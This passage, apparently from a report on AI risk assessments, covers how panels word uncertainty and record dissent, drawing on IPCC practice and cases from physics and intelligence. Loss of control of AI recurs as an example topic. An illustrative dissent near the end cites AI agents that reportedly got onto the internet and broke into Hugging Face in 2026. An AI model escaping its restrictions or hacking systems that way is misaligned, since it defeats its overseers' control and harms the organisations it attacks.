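The table of experts A, B and C records only yes or no, not how sure each expert is. Writers usually convey that with words such as "likely", "plausible" or "some experts think". The IPCC has tried to give such words fixed meanings since its 2001 report, and psychologists have tested whether readers understand them, but the AI assessments do not define them.

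### The IPCC's two scales

In 2007 the IPCC's working groups expressed uncertainty in different ways. The group on the physical climate mostly stated likelihoods, while the group on the effects of climate change mixed likelihoods with levels of confidence, according to *Annex A* (2010), the IPCC's comparison of its old and new approaches. The groups' co-chairs called a meeting in California in July 2010 to agree on one system. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) describes that system, which IPCC authors still used in the cycle that ended in 2023.

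Likelihood is a probability put into words.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The probability ranges for these terms overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors who can justify a narrower range, such as 90–95%, should state it instead of the term.

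Confidence is a judgement about how well the science supports a finding. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. No formula links the ratings to the level, but more evidence and more agreement should raise confidence. In 2007 the IPCC defined "very high confidence" as at least nine chances in ten of being right, which made confidence look like a second probability scale. Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers and told authors not to treat confidence as a probability.

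IPCC authors should normally state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. A card player can say with very high confidence that the next card from a shuffled pack is unlikely to be a heart, because the chance is exactly one in four. A doctor who has read one small trial may also think a side effect unlikely, but with low confidence. An IPCC author in the doctor's position would report the weak evidence and leave out the probability.

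Under the guidance, the form of a statement depends on how much the experts know. The last column of this table applies the rules to AI, which the guidance doesn't cover.

| What the experts know | What the authors print | An AI question that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Little about the causes, or nobody can measure them | The ratings for evidence and agreement, with no confidence level | The chance of losing control of AI |
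| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence, if possible | Data centres' growing use of energy |
| The rough size | Confidence, also in any assumption that matters a lot | Computing power of the largest training runs in 2030 |
| A range | The likelihood of the range if possible, otherwise confidence | Yearly gains in the efficiency of training |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood word or a number | Whether a model will pass a given test by 2028 |
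| A full distribution | A graph or percentiles | Next year's best score on a test, from a survey of forecasters |

Authors must also write what the guidance calls a traceable account, a passage in the chapter explaining how they got from the evidence to the finding. It serves some of the same purposes as the analysis note at ATLAS. Two more rules are relevant to AI. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, because readers will take it to mean a probability near 50%. They should also describe the extremes of the range as well as the middle, since an unlikely event can matter enormously.

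### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, a second could also open the IPCC's table of what its probability terms mean at any time, and two others saw a range printed beside each term. The last column of the table below gives the second group's results.

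The researchers counted a reader as consistent with the IPCC only if the reader's whole range lay inside the official one.

| Term | Official range | Consistent readers, no table | Consistent readers, table available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

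This test is strict, since someone who took "likely" to mean 60% to 90% failed it, though few people would call that a serious misreading. Most readers' ranges overlapped at least partly with the official one. The results for "very unlikely" are more worrying, because about half of each group gave a range entirely above 10%, which excluded every probability the term was meant to cover. The researchers had altered some sentences to balance the terms, which left a few with awkward double negatives, but answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

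*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised a much larger test, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Half the design gave readers a table of the terms' meanings, as the IPCC does, and the other half put the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Readers who saw the range in the sentence matched the official meanings more often, distinguished the terms better and differed less from one another. Their interpretations were also more alike across languages, which matters for reports that governments read in translation.

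A table at the back of a report probably helps so little because few people look at it. In one online survey, readers opened the link to the table about one time in eight. Officials who read assessments as part of their job may be more careful than volunteers, but these experiments did not test them.

The official ranges are part of the problem. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived new ranges from what American readers took the words to mean in daily life. When they checked British and Australian answers, about 40% fitted the new ranges and 26% fitted the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" were much narrower and more extreme than in ordinary usage. Budescu recommended that the IPCC match its ranges to common usage, remove the overlaps, print a range beside every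 term, and let authors narrow it when they know more, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

Budescu worried that readers would take the dangers of climate change too lightly, and told SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that cautious readings could dilute the IPCC's message. For a rare catastrophe, the same drift towards 50% would make readers overestimate the danger. If a panel called human extinction from AI "very unlikely" and meant 2%, many readers would take it to mean well above 10%. The scale is also too coarse at low probabilities for this subject. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and a chance of one in a billion both count as "exceptionally unlikely", although they would justify very different amounts of spending.

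Vague words appeal to a panel that has to agree on a text. Budescu and colleagues point out that such words can accommodate disagreement between experts but create "an illusion of communication". Even unanimous agreement on a word is therefore no evidence that the experts agree on the probability.

### The ice sheet outside the range

Numbers can also hide disagreement, as the IPCC learned with sea level. The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea levels by more than three metres, and much of it rests on rock below sea level, where warming water can undermine it. In its 2001 report, the IPCC described wide agreement that a major loss of this ice was very unlikely before 2100. The next year, the Larsen B ice shelf, further north on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The computer models of the time could not reproduce such rapid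 flow.

The IPCC's 2007 climate report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. These figures left out the effect of rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because there was no consensus on how to estimate it. The top of the range in the 2001 report had been 88 centimetres. The two ranges covered slightly different periods and were calculated differently, but a planner who compared them could easily have concluded that the danger had shrunk, when scientists had become less sure of the upper limit.

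The IPCC stated in the table's heading that its range excluded rapid changes in ice flow, and added in the text that sea level could rise more and that nobody knew enough to give an upper bound. But in 2007 Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill, Mort Webster and Shardul Agrawala argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that policymakers anchor on the numbers that experts agree on. They wanted the IPCC to give as much attention to the extreme possibilities that a consensus leaves out as to the expected outcome.

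In *Discerning Experts* (2019), Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes, Dale Jamieson and colleagues studied how scientists had assessed acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that assessors feel strong pressure to present a single view. In an article about the book, the three gave a hypothetical example. If most scientists think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, and a few think it could reach 100, the group publishes 1 to 10 because everyone accepts that those values are possible. The minority's concern is left out although nobody has refuted it.

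The IPCC handled the problem better in 2021. It gave a likely range for sea-level rise that reached about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions. It also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out. A coastal engineer can use the first figure for an ordinary sea wall and the second for a nuclear power station.

A projection in the 2026 International AI Safety Report has the same gap as the 2007 sea-level range. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could complete software tasks that take experts 30 minutes, with 80% success, and that this length had doubled about every seven months. They wrote that if the trend held, agents would manage tasks lasting several days by 2030. Half an hour at the end of 2025, doubled every seven months for four years, comes to about 58 hours, or a week and a half of work. In July the Independent International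 Scientific Panel on AI cited a doubling time of four to seven months. Doubling every four months would give 2,048 hours, roughly a working year. Bengio and colleagues did warn that AI might accelerate AI research, but they gave numbers only for the steady trend, and readers tend to remember numbers.

### The vocabulary of the AI reports

The introduction to the 2026 edition has no scale like the IPCC's. The glossary has entries for "probabilistic" and "risk" but none for "plausible" or "unlikely". Bengio and colleagues use "likely" for different degrees of certainty. They write that adoption of AI "likely" remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, that AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that risk management will "likely" fail to prevent some incidents. The first is an estimate of something surveys could measure now, and the second is a forecast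 without a date. The third must be close to certain, since incidents have already happened.

Phrases such as "most experts agree" are just as vague. One table lists what "most experts agree" AI cannot do, including solving mathematical problems that require novel insight. It omits how many experts agreed, how confident they were, and when they thought AI might overcome each limit. With dates, the next edition could have checked the experts' forecasts.

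The most useful change in 2026 was to add scenarios and forecasts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, supplied four scenarios for AI in 2030. In the first, progress stalls and AI still needs detailed human support. In the second, progress slows and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, AI can do many professional tasks that take people a month. In the fourth, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. Each scenario comes with a historical parallel, such as aircraft speeds levelling off around 1960 or the cost of DNA sequencing falling faster and faster.

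These descriptions are far more concrete than "slow" and "fast". But Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and say experts have reached little consensus on which is most likely. A minister could read this as four equal chances, or as two serious possibilities and two remote ones. Collecting private estimates from the people who wrote or reviewed the scenarios would have shown her which reading was right, with little extra work.

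The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts include numbers and dates. Experts gave even odds that AI would solve 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. By July 2026 the UN Panel's members were reporting a best score of 88% on a set that includes harder problems. Readers can see that the forecast was badly wrong, whereas nothing that happens before 2030 could disprove a claim that something is "plausible".

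The UN Panel's members define "balanced" as a commitment to weigh data without undue optimism or pessimism, but they define no words for likelihood or confidence. They write that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". An expert who puts the chance of such outcomes at 0.1% and one who puts it at 90% could both accept that statement, so it is easy to agree on but nearly useless for setting priorities.

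They are more candid in their list of seven evidence gaps, which covers the economy, jobs, chemical and biological misuse, the environment, the supply chain, the effects of governance, and the effects on individuals and societies. Printing such a list is good practice, but this one mixes two kinds of ignorance. Researchers have plenty of economic forecasts and disagree because they make different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. For the environment, they lack standard measurements. The IPCC's ratings would separate low agreement from limited evidence, and a government would respond differently to each. It could pay for better measurements of energy use, but more data of the present kind might not resolve the disagreement among economists.

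### One sentence, rewritten

The interim report that Bengio chaired in 2024 contains a typical vague sentence: "Some experts think a slowdown of progress is by far most likely ..." It gives no date, measure of progress or count of experts. The word "possible" also lets the two groups overlap, because a person can think a slowdown is by far most likely and still think extremely rapid progress is possible.

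An updated version would first have to define a slowdown. The UN Panel's members reproduce an Epoch AI index that combines about 40 tests. It rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 afterwards. The writers could define a slowdown as an average rise in the index of less than 8 points a year from 2027 to 2030, and ask 20 experts privately how likely one is. The experts and percentages in the following versions are invented.

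- With a range: "Our 20 members' estimates of the chance of a slowdown run from 10% to 80%."
- With the split: "Thirteen of our 20 members put the chance of a slowdown at 10% to 20%. The other seven put it at 60% to 80%."
- With the assumption: "Thirteen members expect AI to speed up AI research, and put the chance of a slowdown at 10% to 20%. The other seven expect shortages of electricity and training data to come first, and put it at 60% to 80%. If they assume such shortages, the thirteen raise their estimates to 50% to 60%."

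The range is accurate but not very helpful. No term on the IPCC's scale covers it, and a reader may settle on the middle, 45%, which none of the 20 members believes. The split corrects that impression but doesn't explain why the members disagree. The version with the assumption shows that they disagree mostly about shortages, since the gap between the two camps' midpoints falls from 55 points to 15 once both assume shortages. Officials can watch power supplies and data markets to learn over time which figures to take more seriously.

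That version is more than twice as long as the original, so writers could not treat every sentence this way, but they could do it for the ten or twenty claims in an executive summary. They would also have to ask the conditional question during elicitation, because they could not reconstruct the answers while drafting.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that experts disagree about whether AI could dramatically accelerate AI research, then cited a pilot study that asked for the chance that six years of progress would be compressed into two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. "Forecasters" raised their estimate to 18% for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The passage doesn't specify which group this was, but judging by the numbers it must be the superforecasters. If so, that one assumption removes most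 of the gap between the groups, provided the experts' estimate wouldn't also rise. The passage doesn't give the experts' estimate under the same assumption, so readers can't tell whether the groups converge.

### The case against numbers

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words, and Budescu reports that they avoid exact figures partly because these suggest false precision. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same serious objection to estimates of extinction risk. Journalists will also repeat a figure such as 12% without the conditions attached to it, while a verbal estimate is at least easier to recognise as a judgement.

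Readers of a word like "unlikely" still form some idea of a probability, and experiments show that it is often not the one the writer had in mind. Leaving out the number prevents readers from checking the claim without making the writer's own estimate any less precise. Writers can avoid much of the false precision by giving rounded ranges and stating whether they come from measurements, a model or a poll of the panel. Any condition on an estimate should go in the same sentence as the number, so that journalists are less likely to omit it.

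The ice-sheet case is a better argument against numbers, because presenting a careful estimate as a range misled readers. The remedy is to state beside the range what it excludes, with a rough figure for the excluded part if any expert will defend one, as the IPCC did in 2021. Under the IPCC's rules, experts who can't defend any figure give only the ratings for evidence and agreement. A panel could do the same for the gravest AI risks, giving "limited evidence, low agreement" as its collective finding and printing members' private estimates underneath, labelled as individual opinions. Sceptics about forecasting could accept this because the panel would not be claiming to know the probability, and the minister would still see how far apart her advisers are.

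## Recording dissent

A panel member who thinks a passage is wrong can't explain why in an anonymous estimate. Many expert bodies therefore allow dissent notes, which are signed statements of disagreement with part of a report, printed in or alongside it. The clearest example in the international AI assessments is a page with two notes by the same member.

### "Differing views"

Bengio's interim report of May 2024 has a page headed "Differing views" just before the glossary. Bengio and his staff had offered all 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel the chance to record a disagreement there, but only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a state agency that funded research, did.

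In his first note, Seoighe objected that the tone was excessively negative. He feared that readers would think the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that the report would therefore have less influence on policymakers. In his second note, he asked for later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to cover regulation as well as technical remedies. He also wanted them to explain how human rights assessments can reduce risks before anyone builds or releases a system, and he called the lack of such an explanation a significant omission.

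These complaints are reasonable, but neither disputes a finding. Elsewhere in the document, Bengio and his writers reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible and others thought it likely, but named none of them. Readers could therefore identify who disliked the tone, but not who took either side in the most serious dispute. The notes give no page numbers or examples, and Bengio printed no reply, so it is hard to know which sentences Seoighe found too bleak or whether the writers thought his objection had merit.

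The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a set of principles published in February 2024, sets out a procedure for handling dissent. The Chair and his staff first try to bring the panel to consensus. If meetings fail, the Chair decides the text. Members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. When it announced the principles, the government said they drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, whose rules call for documents to represent differing scientific views when its member governments can't reach consensus.

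This arrangement is sensible because no member can hold up publication by refusing to agree, and a member who loses the argument can still tell readers about it. But the government gave this right only to the advisory panel, and not to the writers or the senior advisers, who included Narayanan and Russell, even though researchers with opposing views of the science were most likely to need it.

The other 31 panel members recorded no dissent, which is only weak evidence that they agreed with the text. Bengio's disclaimer did not commit any of them to it, and he acknowledged that everyone had worked extremely fast. A member with a full-time job elsewhere and one or two mild objections may have decided not to pursue them.

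Seoighe got some of what he wanted. On the opening page of the January 2025 edition, Bengio and his contributors added that AI helps people and organisations in most of its uses, a point they had not made on the corresponding page of the interim report. They may have had other reasons for adding it. The 2025 contents list has no section on human rights or education, and the 2026 edition moved further from his request by concentrating on emerging risks. The UN Panel later covered most of these subjects, with sections on human rights, democracy and education.

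It is less clear whether a member could still record a dissent today. The 2024 rules covered the first two publications, including the January 2025 edition. Seoighe was still on the panel for that edition. Its contents list shows no page of differing views, though a member could have used a footnote. The contributors wrote, as they had in 2024, that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they did not say who disagreed about what.

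The evidence is mixed on whether panel members could record dissent in the 2026 edition. The UK government had said that the rules should be reviewed before any further report. In July 2025 its web page on the panel still described the option to note dissenting views, but the last edit to that page had only updated the list of members. Bengio and colleagues then wrote that the panel had "provided technical feedback only" and that the writers used reviewers' comments where appropriate. Their contents list has no page for dissent, and the opening description of the project no longer includes the statement that the experts disagree. A government reading the report can't tell whether members had no objections or had no way to record them. The report could fix this with one sentence giving the number of members who were offered the option and the number who used it.

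### Broad consensus at the UN

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describe their mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements, but their July 2026 report has no page for disagreements among the members. They instead include a disclaimer that the text represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. They also "affirm their broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

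The disclaimer makes clear that the agreement is loose, but it doesn't specify how many members have to accept a claim before it goes in. If ten of the 40 rejected a sentence, 75% would still support it, and most people would call that broad. The list of seven evidence gaps doesn't show where members disagreed, because it covers what researchers in general don't know. Officials state in the UN Panel's answers to common questions that the UN doesn't review or approve the findings, but they don't explain how members settle disagreements.

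Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel has smoothed over differences that forty experts from many disciplines and regions were bound to have. They slightly misquote the Panel's disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean every member disagrees with something. The Panel wrote only that it didn't expect complete endorsement. Their main criticism still holds. They want the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its way of handling minority positions, and to present competing views with the basis for each.

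They also ask for meeting summaries and records of deliberation, a request that is harder to judge. Scientists may defend their first thoughts longer than they should if they know strangers will read them. Publishing the threshold and the disagreements that remain at the end would give readers most of the benefit without that risk.

A year before the report, researchers proposed a more formal design to the UN in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). Experts would draft the annual report, and a separate advisory council, intended to give the report political legitimacy, would review the draft. Council members could add footnotes with dissenting opinions. They could also amend the wording by a two-thirds vote on each change, and approve the whole report by two-thirds if they couldn't reach consensus. The researchers acknowledged that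 the IPCC works differently, but argued that voting might suit AI because the subject is broader than any traditional scientific panel's.

The General Assembly created no such council, and scientists would have had good reason to worry about one that could rewrite their findings. But a two-thirds rule is easy to understand. In a body of 40, a sentence needs 27 votes, so it could pass with up to 13 members opposed. The UN Panel could adopt a published threshold and the footnotes without the council.

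The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had about three months, so its members can fairly cite a lack of time. Forty one-page notes would also have made its report of roughly 60 pages two-thirds longer. But the panel will present its next annual report in May 2027, which leaves time to settle a procedure for recording dissent before drafting ends.

### Names missing from physics papers

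Physicists have a simpler way to dissent: taking their names off the paper. In 2008 a team at CDF, the Fermilab experiment, found many muons, heavier relatives of the electron, that seemed to originate outside the pipe carrying the particle beams, farther from the collision than the team could account for. Some of the collisions had also produced strange clusters of muons. The team wrote that it could not explain them with its current understanding of the detector.

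After a long internal argument, CDF released the paper at the end of October, and roughly a third of its 600 or so members left their names off. A few days later, seven members published a separate paper under their own names only, suggesting that a chain of unknown particles might be responsible. In 2009 the rival experiment D0 looked for the same muons and found no significant excess, and the effect never became a discovery.

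CDF handled this better than it may seem. Its leaders allowed publication of a result that nobody had managed to explain away, and they didn't require everyone to sign it. Those who trusted the measurement signed, and only the seven who wanted to argue for new particles had to defend that claim. An AI panel could divide its work the same way. All its members might accept an account of how models behaved in laboratory tests, and smaller named groups could then publish opposing interpretations of what the tests imply about loss of control.

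The method's weakness is that a missing name doesn't show why someone objected. Readers of the CDF paper would have had to compare its author list with an earlier one to learn that anyone had objected, and even then they couldn't have told which step of the analysis was doubted by the physicists who left their names off.

That weakness did more harm at OPERA, the Italian experiment that reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. The neutrinos came from CERN, about 730 kilometres away, and seemed to arrive roughly 60 billionths of a second before light would have. OPERA's leaders announced the result in September 2011 and asked other physicists to look for mistakes. About 15 of the collaboration's members, out of fewer than 200, did not sign the paper, and many of them thought it was too early to publish.

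In November the team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and again found them about 60 nanoseconds early. The shorter pulses dealt with one suspected error, since with long pulses nobody could tell exactly when each neutrino had set out. The result persuaded some of the doubters to sign. But the new test used the same clocks and cables as the first, so it would have reproduced any fault in them.

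The badly connected optical cable had made the neutrinos seem about 73 nanoseconds early, and a clock that ran slightly fast had made them seem about 15 nanoseconds late. The difference of 58 nanoseconds accounts for almost the whole effect. OPERA disclosed the problems in February 2012, and in March another experiment in the same laboratory, ICARUS, found neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. At the end of that month a motion of no confidence in OPERA's leaders fell short of the votes it needed, but the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned.

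The people who refused to sign were right that the result was premature, though they hadn't found the cable. If the paper had included a paragraph from them on which parts of the timing system they wanted independently checked, outsiders would have known where to look first, and the November test might have addressed the right problem.

### Dissents that give their reasons

Committees at the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, also aim for consensus. A member who can't accept it may write a dissent, which the academies publish with the report. In a 2002 study of fuel economy standards for cars, for example, most of the committee estimated that manufacturers' shift to lighter and smaller vehicles in the 1970s and early 1980s had probably led to between 1,300 and 2,600 additional deaths on American roads in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller,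 accepted the rest of the study but argued in an appendix that the evidence on weight and safety was too uncertain to support such a number.

Unlike Seoighe's, their note addressed one claim, gave an argument that other specialists could test, and was narrow enough to show that the two members had no comparable objection to the other chapters. An official could use most of the study with more confidence than before and treat the estimate of deaths with caution.

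In 2011, a committee went further and answered a dissent. The Institute of Medicine, then part of the National Academies, had asked 16 experts which preventive services for women health insurers should have to cover without charge. Their list included contraception. One of them, the economist Anthony Lo Sasso, objected that the committee had worked too quickly and had not weighed the evidence by consistent and transparent criteria. The institute printed his statement with a response from his colleagues, so readers could judge both sides. The dissent did not prevent a decision, and the government adopted the recommendations within two weeks.

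Some bodies regulate the form of a dissent. A US government commission on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, set its rules in *Guidelines for Dissenting Report(s)*. Only voting members could write a dissent. They had to give their name and affiliation and explain their vote against a specific recommendation in no more than one page. Members who wrote a joint dissent still had only one page. The commission attached the dissents to its report as an appendix. The page limit spares readers long dissents, but it is harsh on a group with a complicated case. A fixed number of words per disputed claim would be fairer.

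American intelligence agencies have the most experience with formal dissent. When they produce a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, an agency that disagrees can add its own view under its own name. In October 2002 they completed an estimate on Iraq's weapons in about three weeks. Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case. Most agencies also thought that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium, but the State Department's analysts and the Department of Energy, which employs the government's enrichment specialists, thought the tubes probably had another purpose.

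The dissenters were right. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had wanted the tubes for conventional rockets. But the dissents had little effect on the decision to go to war. A few days after completing the secret estimate, the government had published an unclassified version, which reported only that "some" specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons and left out the State Department's broader objection. Congress voted to authorise war the following week.

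Where a dissent appeared in the secret document mattered too. The State Department's analysts had called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but did so in an annex dozens of pages after the main judgements. In 2004 the Washington Post reported that no more than six senators had read past the summary. President Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

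The estimate also shows that a right to dissent can't correct an assumption that every panel member shares, because someone has to doubt a claim to dissent from it. The State Department's analysts shared the general belief that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

### Should a panel want agreement at all?

Experts often have a motive to hide their disagreements. In "Masking Disagreement among Experts" (2006), the philosopher John Beatty examined a US National Academy of Sciences panel of geneticists that in 1956 recommended limiting the average person's reproductive cells to 10 roentgens of radiation from artificial sources before the age of 30. The geneticists had disagreed about the harm, and Beatty found that concern for their credibility and authority influenced how much of their disagreement they reported.

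A panel member may hide his disagreement because he thinks officials will ignore experts who quarrel, and that even a compromise he partly rejects is better than a decision by people who know nothing about the subject. If every member does this, the panel will publish a united view that none of them fully accepts. Officials will then trust the recommendation more than the panel does, and if they later learn of the disagreement, they will have reason to distrust the panel's next recommendation.

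Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore proposed an alternative in "Should We Aim for Consensus?" (2010). They argued that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding near-unanimity makes the discussion worse and the report less honest. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it. A minority that the others can't simply dismiss improves the deliberation by forcing them to answer real objections.

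They called their alternative "deliberative acceptance". Members agree to let a conclusion stand as the group's position even if they still think it is wrong, provided the group has dealt properly with their objections. The group then accurately reports how many members remain unpersuaded. If 30 members of the UN Panel endorsed a claim about loss of control and the other ten confirmed that they disagreed but had been given a fair hearing, readers would learn more than they do from a statement vague enough for all 40 to sign.

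A panel could do this by adding one line to each dissent note, in which the author states whether the group properly considered the objection. Lo Sasso, who complained largely about the process, would probably have refused to say that it had. Some members might vouch for a bad process out of politeness, but a refusal would be informative.

Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science, goes further and doubts that scientists should aim for consensus. In *Social Empiricism* (2001) she argued that dissent is healthy as long as scientists divide their effort among rival theories roughly in line with the evidence for each, and that consensus is appropriate only when one theory accounts for all the successes. She later studied the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health ran from 1977 to 2013. At each one, a panel heard evidence on a disputed medical question for about two days,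 drafted its conclusions overnight and presented them the next day. Solomon found that specialists had often reached agreement before the conference met, so the conference mainly publicised a settled answer.

Her argument applies well to some disputes about AI. Nobody needs 40 experts to agree now on whether progress will slow before 2030, and governments can pay for research that would be useful in either case. It applies less well to the minister, who must either require safety tests or not and can't split her decision between rival theories. She can still decide without unanimity among her advisers, but she needs to know which view has more support, how strong the other is and what would happen if she acted on the wrong one.

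Haixin Dang, another philosopher, argued in "Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?" (2019) that a group can be justified in making a claim even if its members disagree about why it is true, as long as that disagreement is itself justified. She also argued that a range of reasons can be a strength. This fits the history of neutral currents, where members of the same experiments became convinced by different evidence.

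Dang's point also applies to experts B and C from the voting example, who both deny that there is a serious risk of losing control, but for incompatible reasons. Their shared conclusion holds if either is right, so in one sense their disagreement makes the conclusion more secure. But if events disproved one reason, the conclusion would rest entirely on the other, and one of the two experts already rejects that reason.

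### Doubt on purpose

The most serious objection to printing dissents is that people who create doubt for profit could use them. A tobacco company executive wrote in a 1969 memo that doubt was the industry's product, because it competed with the facts about smoking in the public's mind. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how a small group of scientists, some with industry ties, used similar tactics against findings on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. An AI company that wanted to delay a safety law would gain from a page on which a few experts called the danger unproven. Someone who wanted to frighten the public could misuse the same page.

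In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, who work on ethics and the philosophy of science, acknowledge that bad dissent can confuse the public, delay policies and use up the time of researchers who have to answer it. They also think dissent is essential to science, because it exposes assumptions that a community no longer notices. They examine proposals to identify harmful dissent by looking for bad faith, a refusal to follow scientific standards, or errors that would harm other people. They conclude that none of these works reliably and that attempts to suppress harmful dissent are likely to silence useful critics and reduce trust.

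They are probably right about policing dissent in general, but a panel deciding what to print in its own report has a smaller problem. If it rejects an author's note, the author can still publish it elsewhere. The panel only has to judge whether the note helps readers, not anyone's motives. Four tests would be enough to decide most cases.

- The author took part in the panel's discussions and signs the note.
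- The note identifies the sentence it disputes and offers a replacement.
- It gives the evidence or assumption behind the disagreement, and describes what would change the author's mind.
- The author raised the objection early enough for the other members to answer it.

The panel should then print its answer next to the note, along with any relevant interests the author has declared. The Chair shouldn't apply the tests alone, since he has usually approved the disputed sentence. When it is unclear whether a note passes, the panel should print it. These tests wouldn't exclude a skilful dissenter on a company's payroll, and they shouldn't, because a person with a financial interest can still have found a real mistake, and the note would let readers check the claim.

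A comparison of the earlier cases shows how rarely a dissent has met even basic standards.

| Dissent | Could readers tell who dissented? | Did it dispute a specific claim? | Where could officials find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDF members, 2008 | Only by comparing author lists | No | Nowhere in the paper |
| Greene and Keller, 2002 | Yes | Yes, the estimate of deaths | Appendix |
| State Department analysts, 2002 | Yes, by agency | Yes | The secret estimate, but not the public version |
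| Lo Sasso, 2011 | Yes | Partly, since he also disputed the method | Appendix, with a reply |
| Seoighe, 2024 | Yes | No, he disputed the tone and scope | The last page before the glossary |

A note can pass all four tests and still be short. Members of the UN Panel wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". Here is an invented dissent from that sentence and an invented reply.

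> Two of our 40 members would replace "are lacking" with "have had little testing in ordinary use". They think restricting what AI systems can reach works for the products now on sale, and that the evidence against this comes mostly from staged laboratory tests. They would change their minds if a system got past such restrictions outside a laboratory. The other 38 reply that this happened in 2026, when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The two attribute that incident to careless supervision.

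In under a hundred words, the minister learns that the dispute is mainly about how to interpret one incident, which she can ask her officials to investigate. She also learns that there are two dissenters, so she is less likely to mistake them for half the field. The number matters because journalists like to present two sides, and one dissenter on a panel of 40 can easily get as much attention as the other 39 combined.

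Once about a quarter of the members reject a sentence, the panel should rewrite it to describe the split and what each camp assumes. A note of dissent no longer fits, because the panel barely has a consensus. Rewriting the sentence also avoids an argument about which side is the minority. For example, four of the ten experts whose estimates formed two camps put the chance of losing control at 40%, and four is too many for a footnote.

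Some members won't want to sign a dissenting note. Seoighe could complain about the tone at little risk, but a company employee who thinks her employer's safeguards are inadequate, or a member whose government cares about the outcome, may stay quiet. Anonymous notes would protect such people, but readers couldn't check the writers' interests. The private estimates are a better way for these members to disagree. If eight members privately reject a claim and nobody signs a note against it, the panel should report this and try to find out why.

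A dissent also has to appear wherever the claim does, as the Iraq estimate showed. If a member of the UN Panel had disputed its central warning about safeguards, a note in the full report would have reached only a small share of the people who saw the warning on the UN's web page. The UN would have needed to mention the disagreement on that page and in the press release too.

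## Reviewing drafts, the final say and later corrections

A dissent note is a last resort for a member who has failed to change the text. Before that stage, reviewers send in objections and someone decides which ones to act on. At the IPCC, scientists decide for the chapters and governments decide for the summary. In the AI assessments, the writers decide for the whole report.

### A reply to every comment

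In a fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) describes three rounds of review. The authors first send a full draft to outside experts, and anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to review it. The authors then revise it, write a first version of the summary for policymakers, and send both to experts and governments. After another revision, governments comment in writing on the summary and then meet to approve it.

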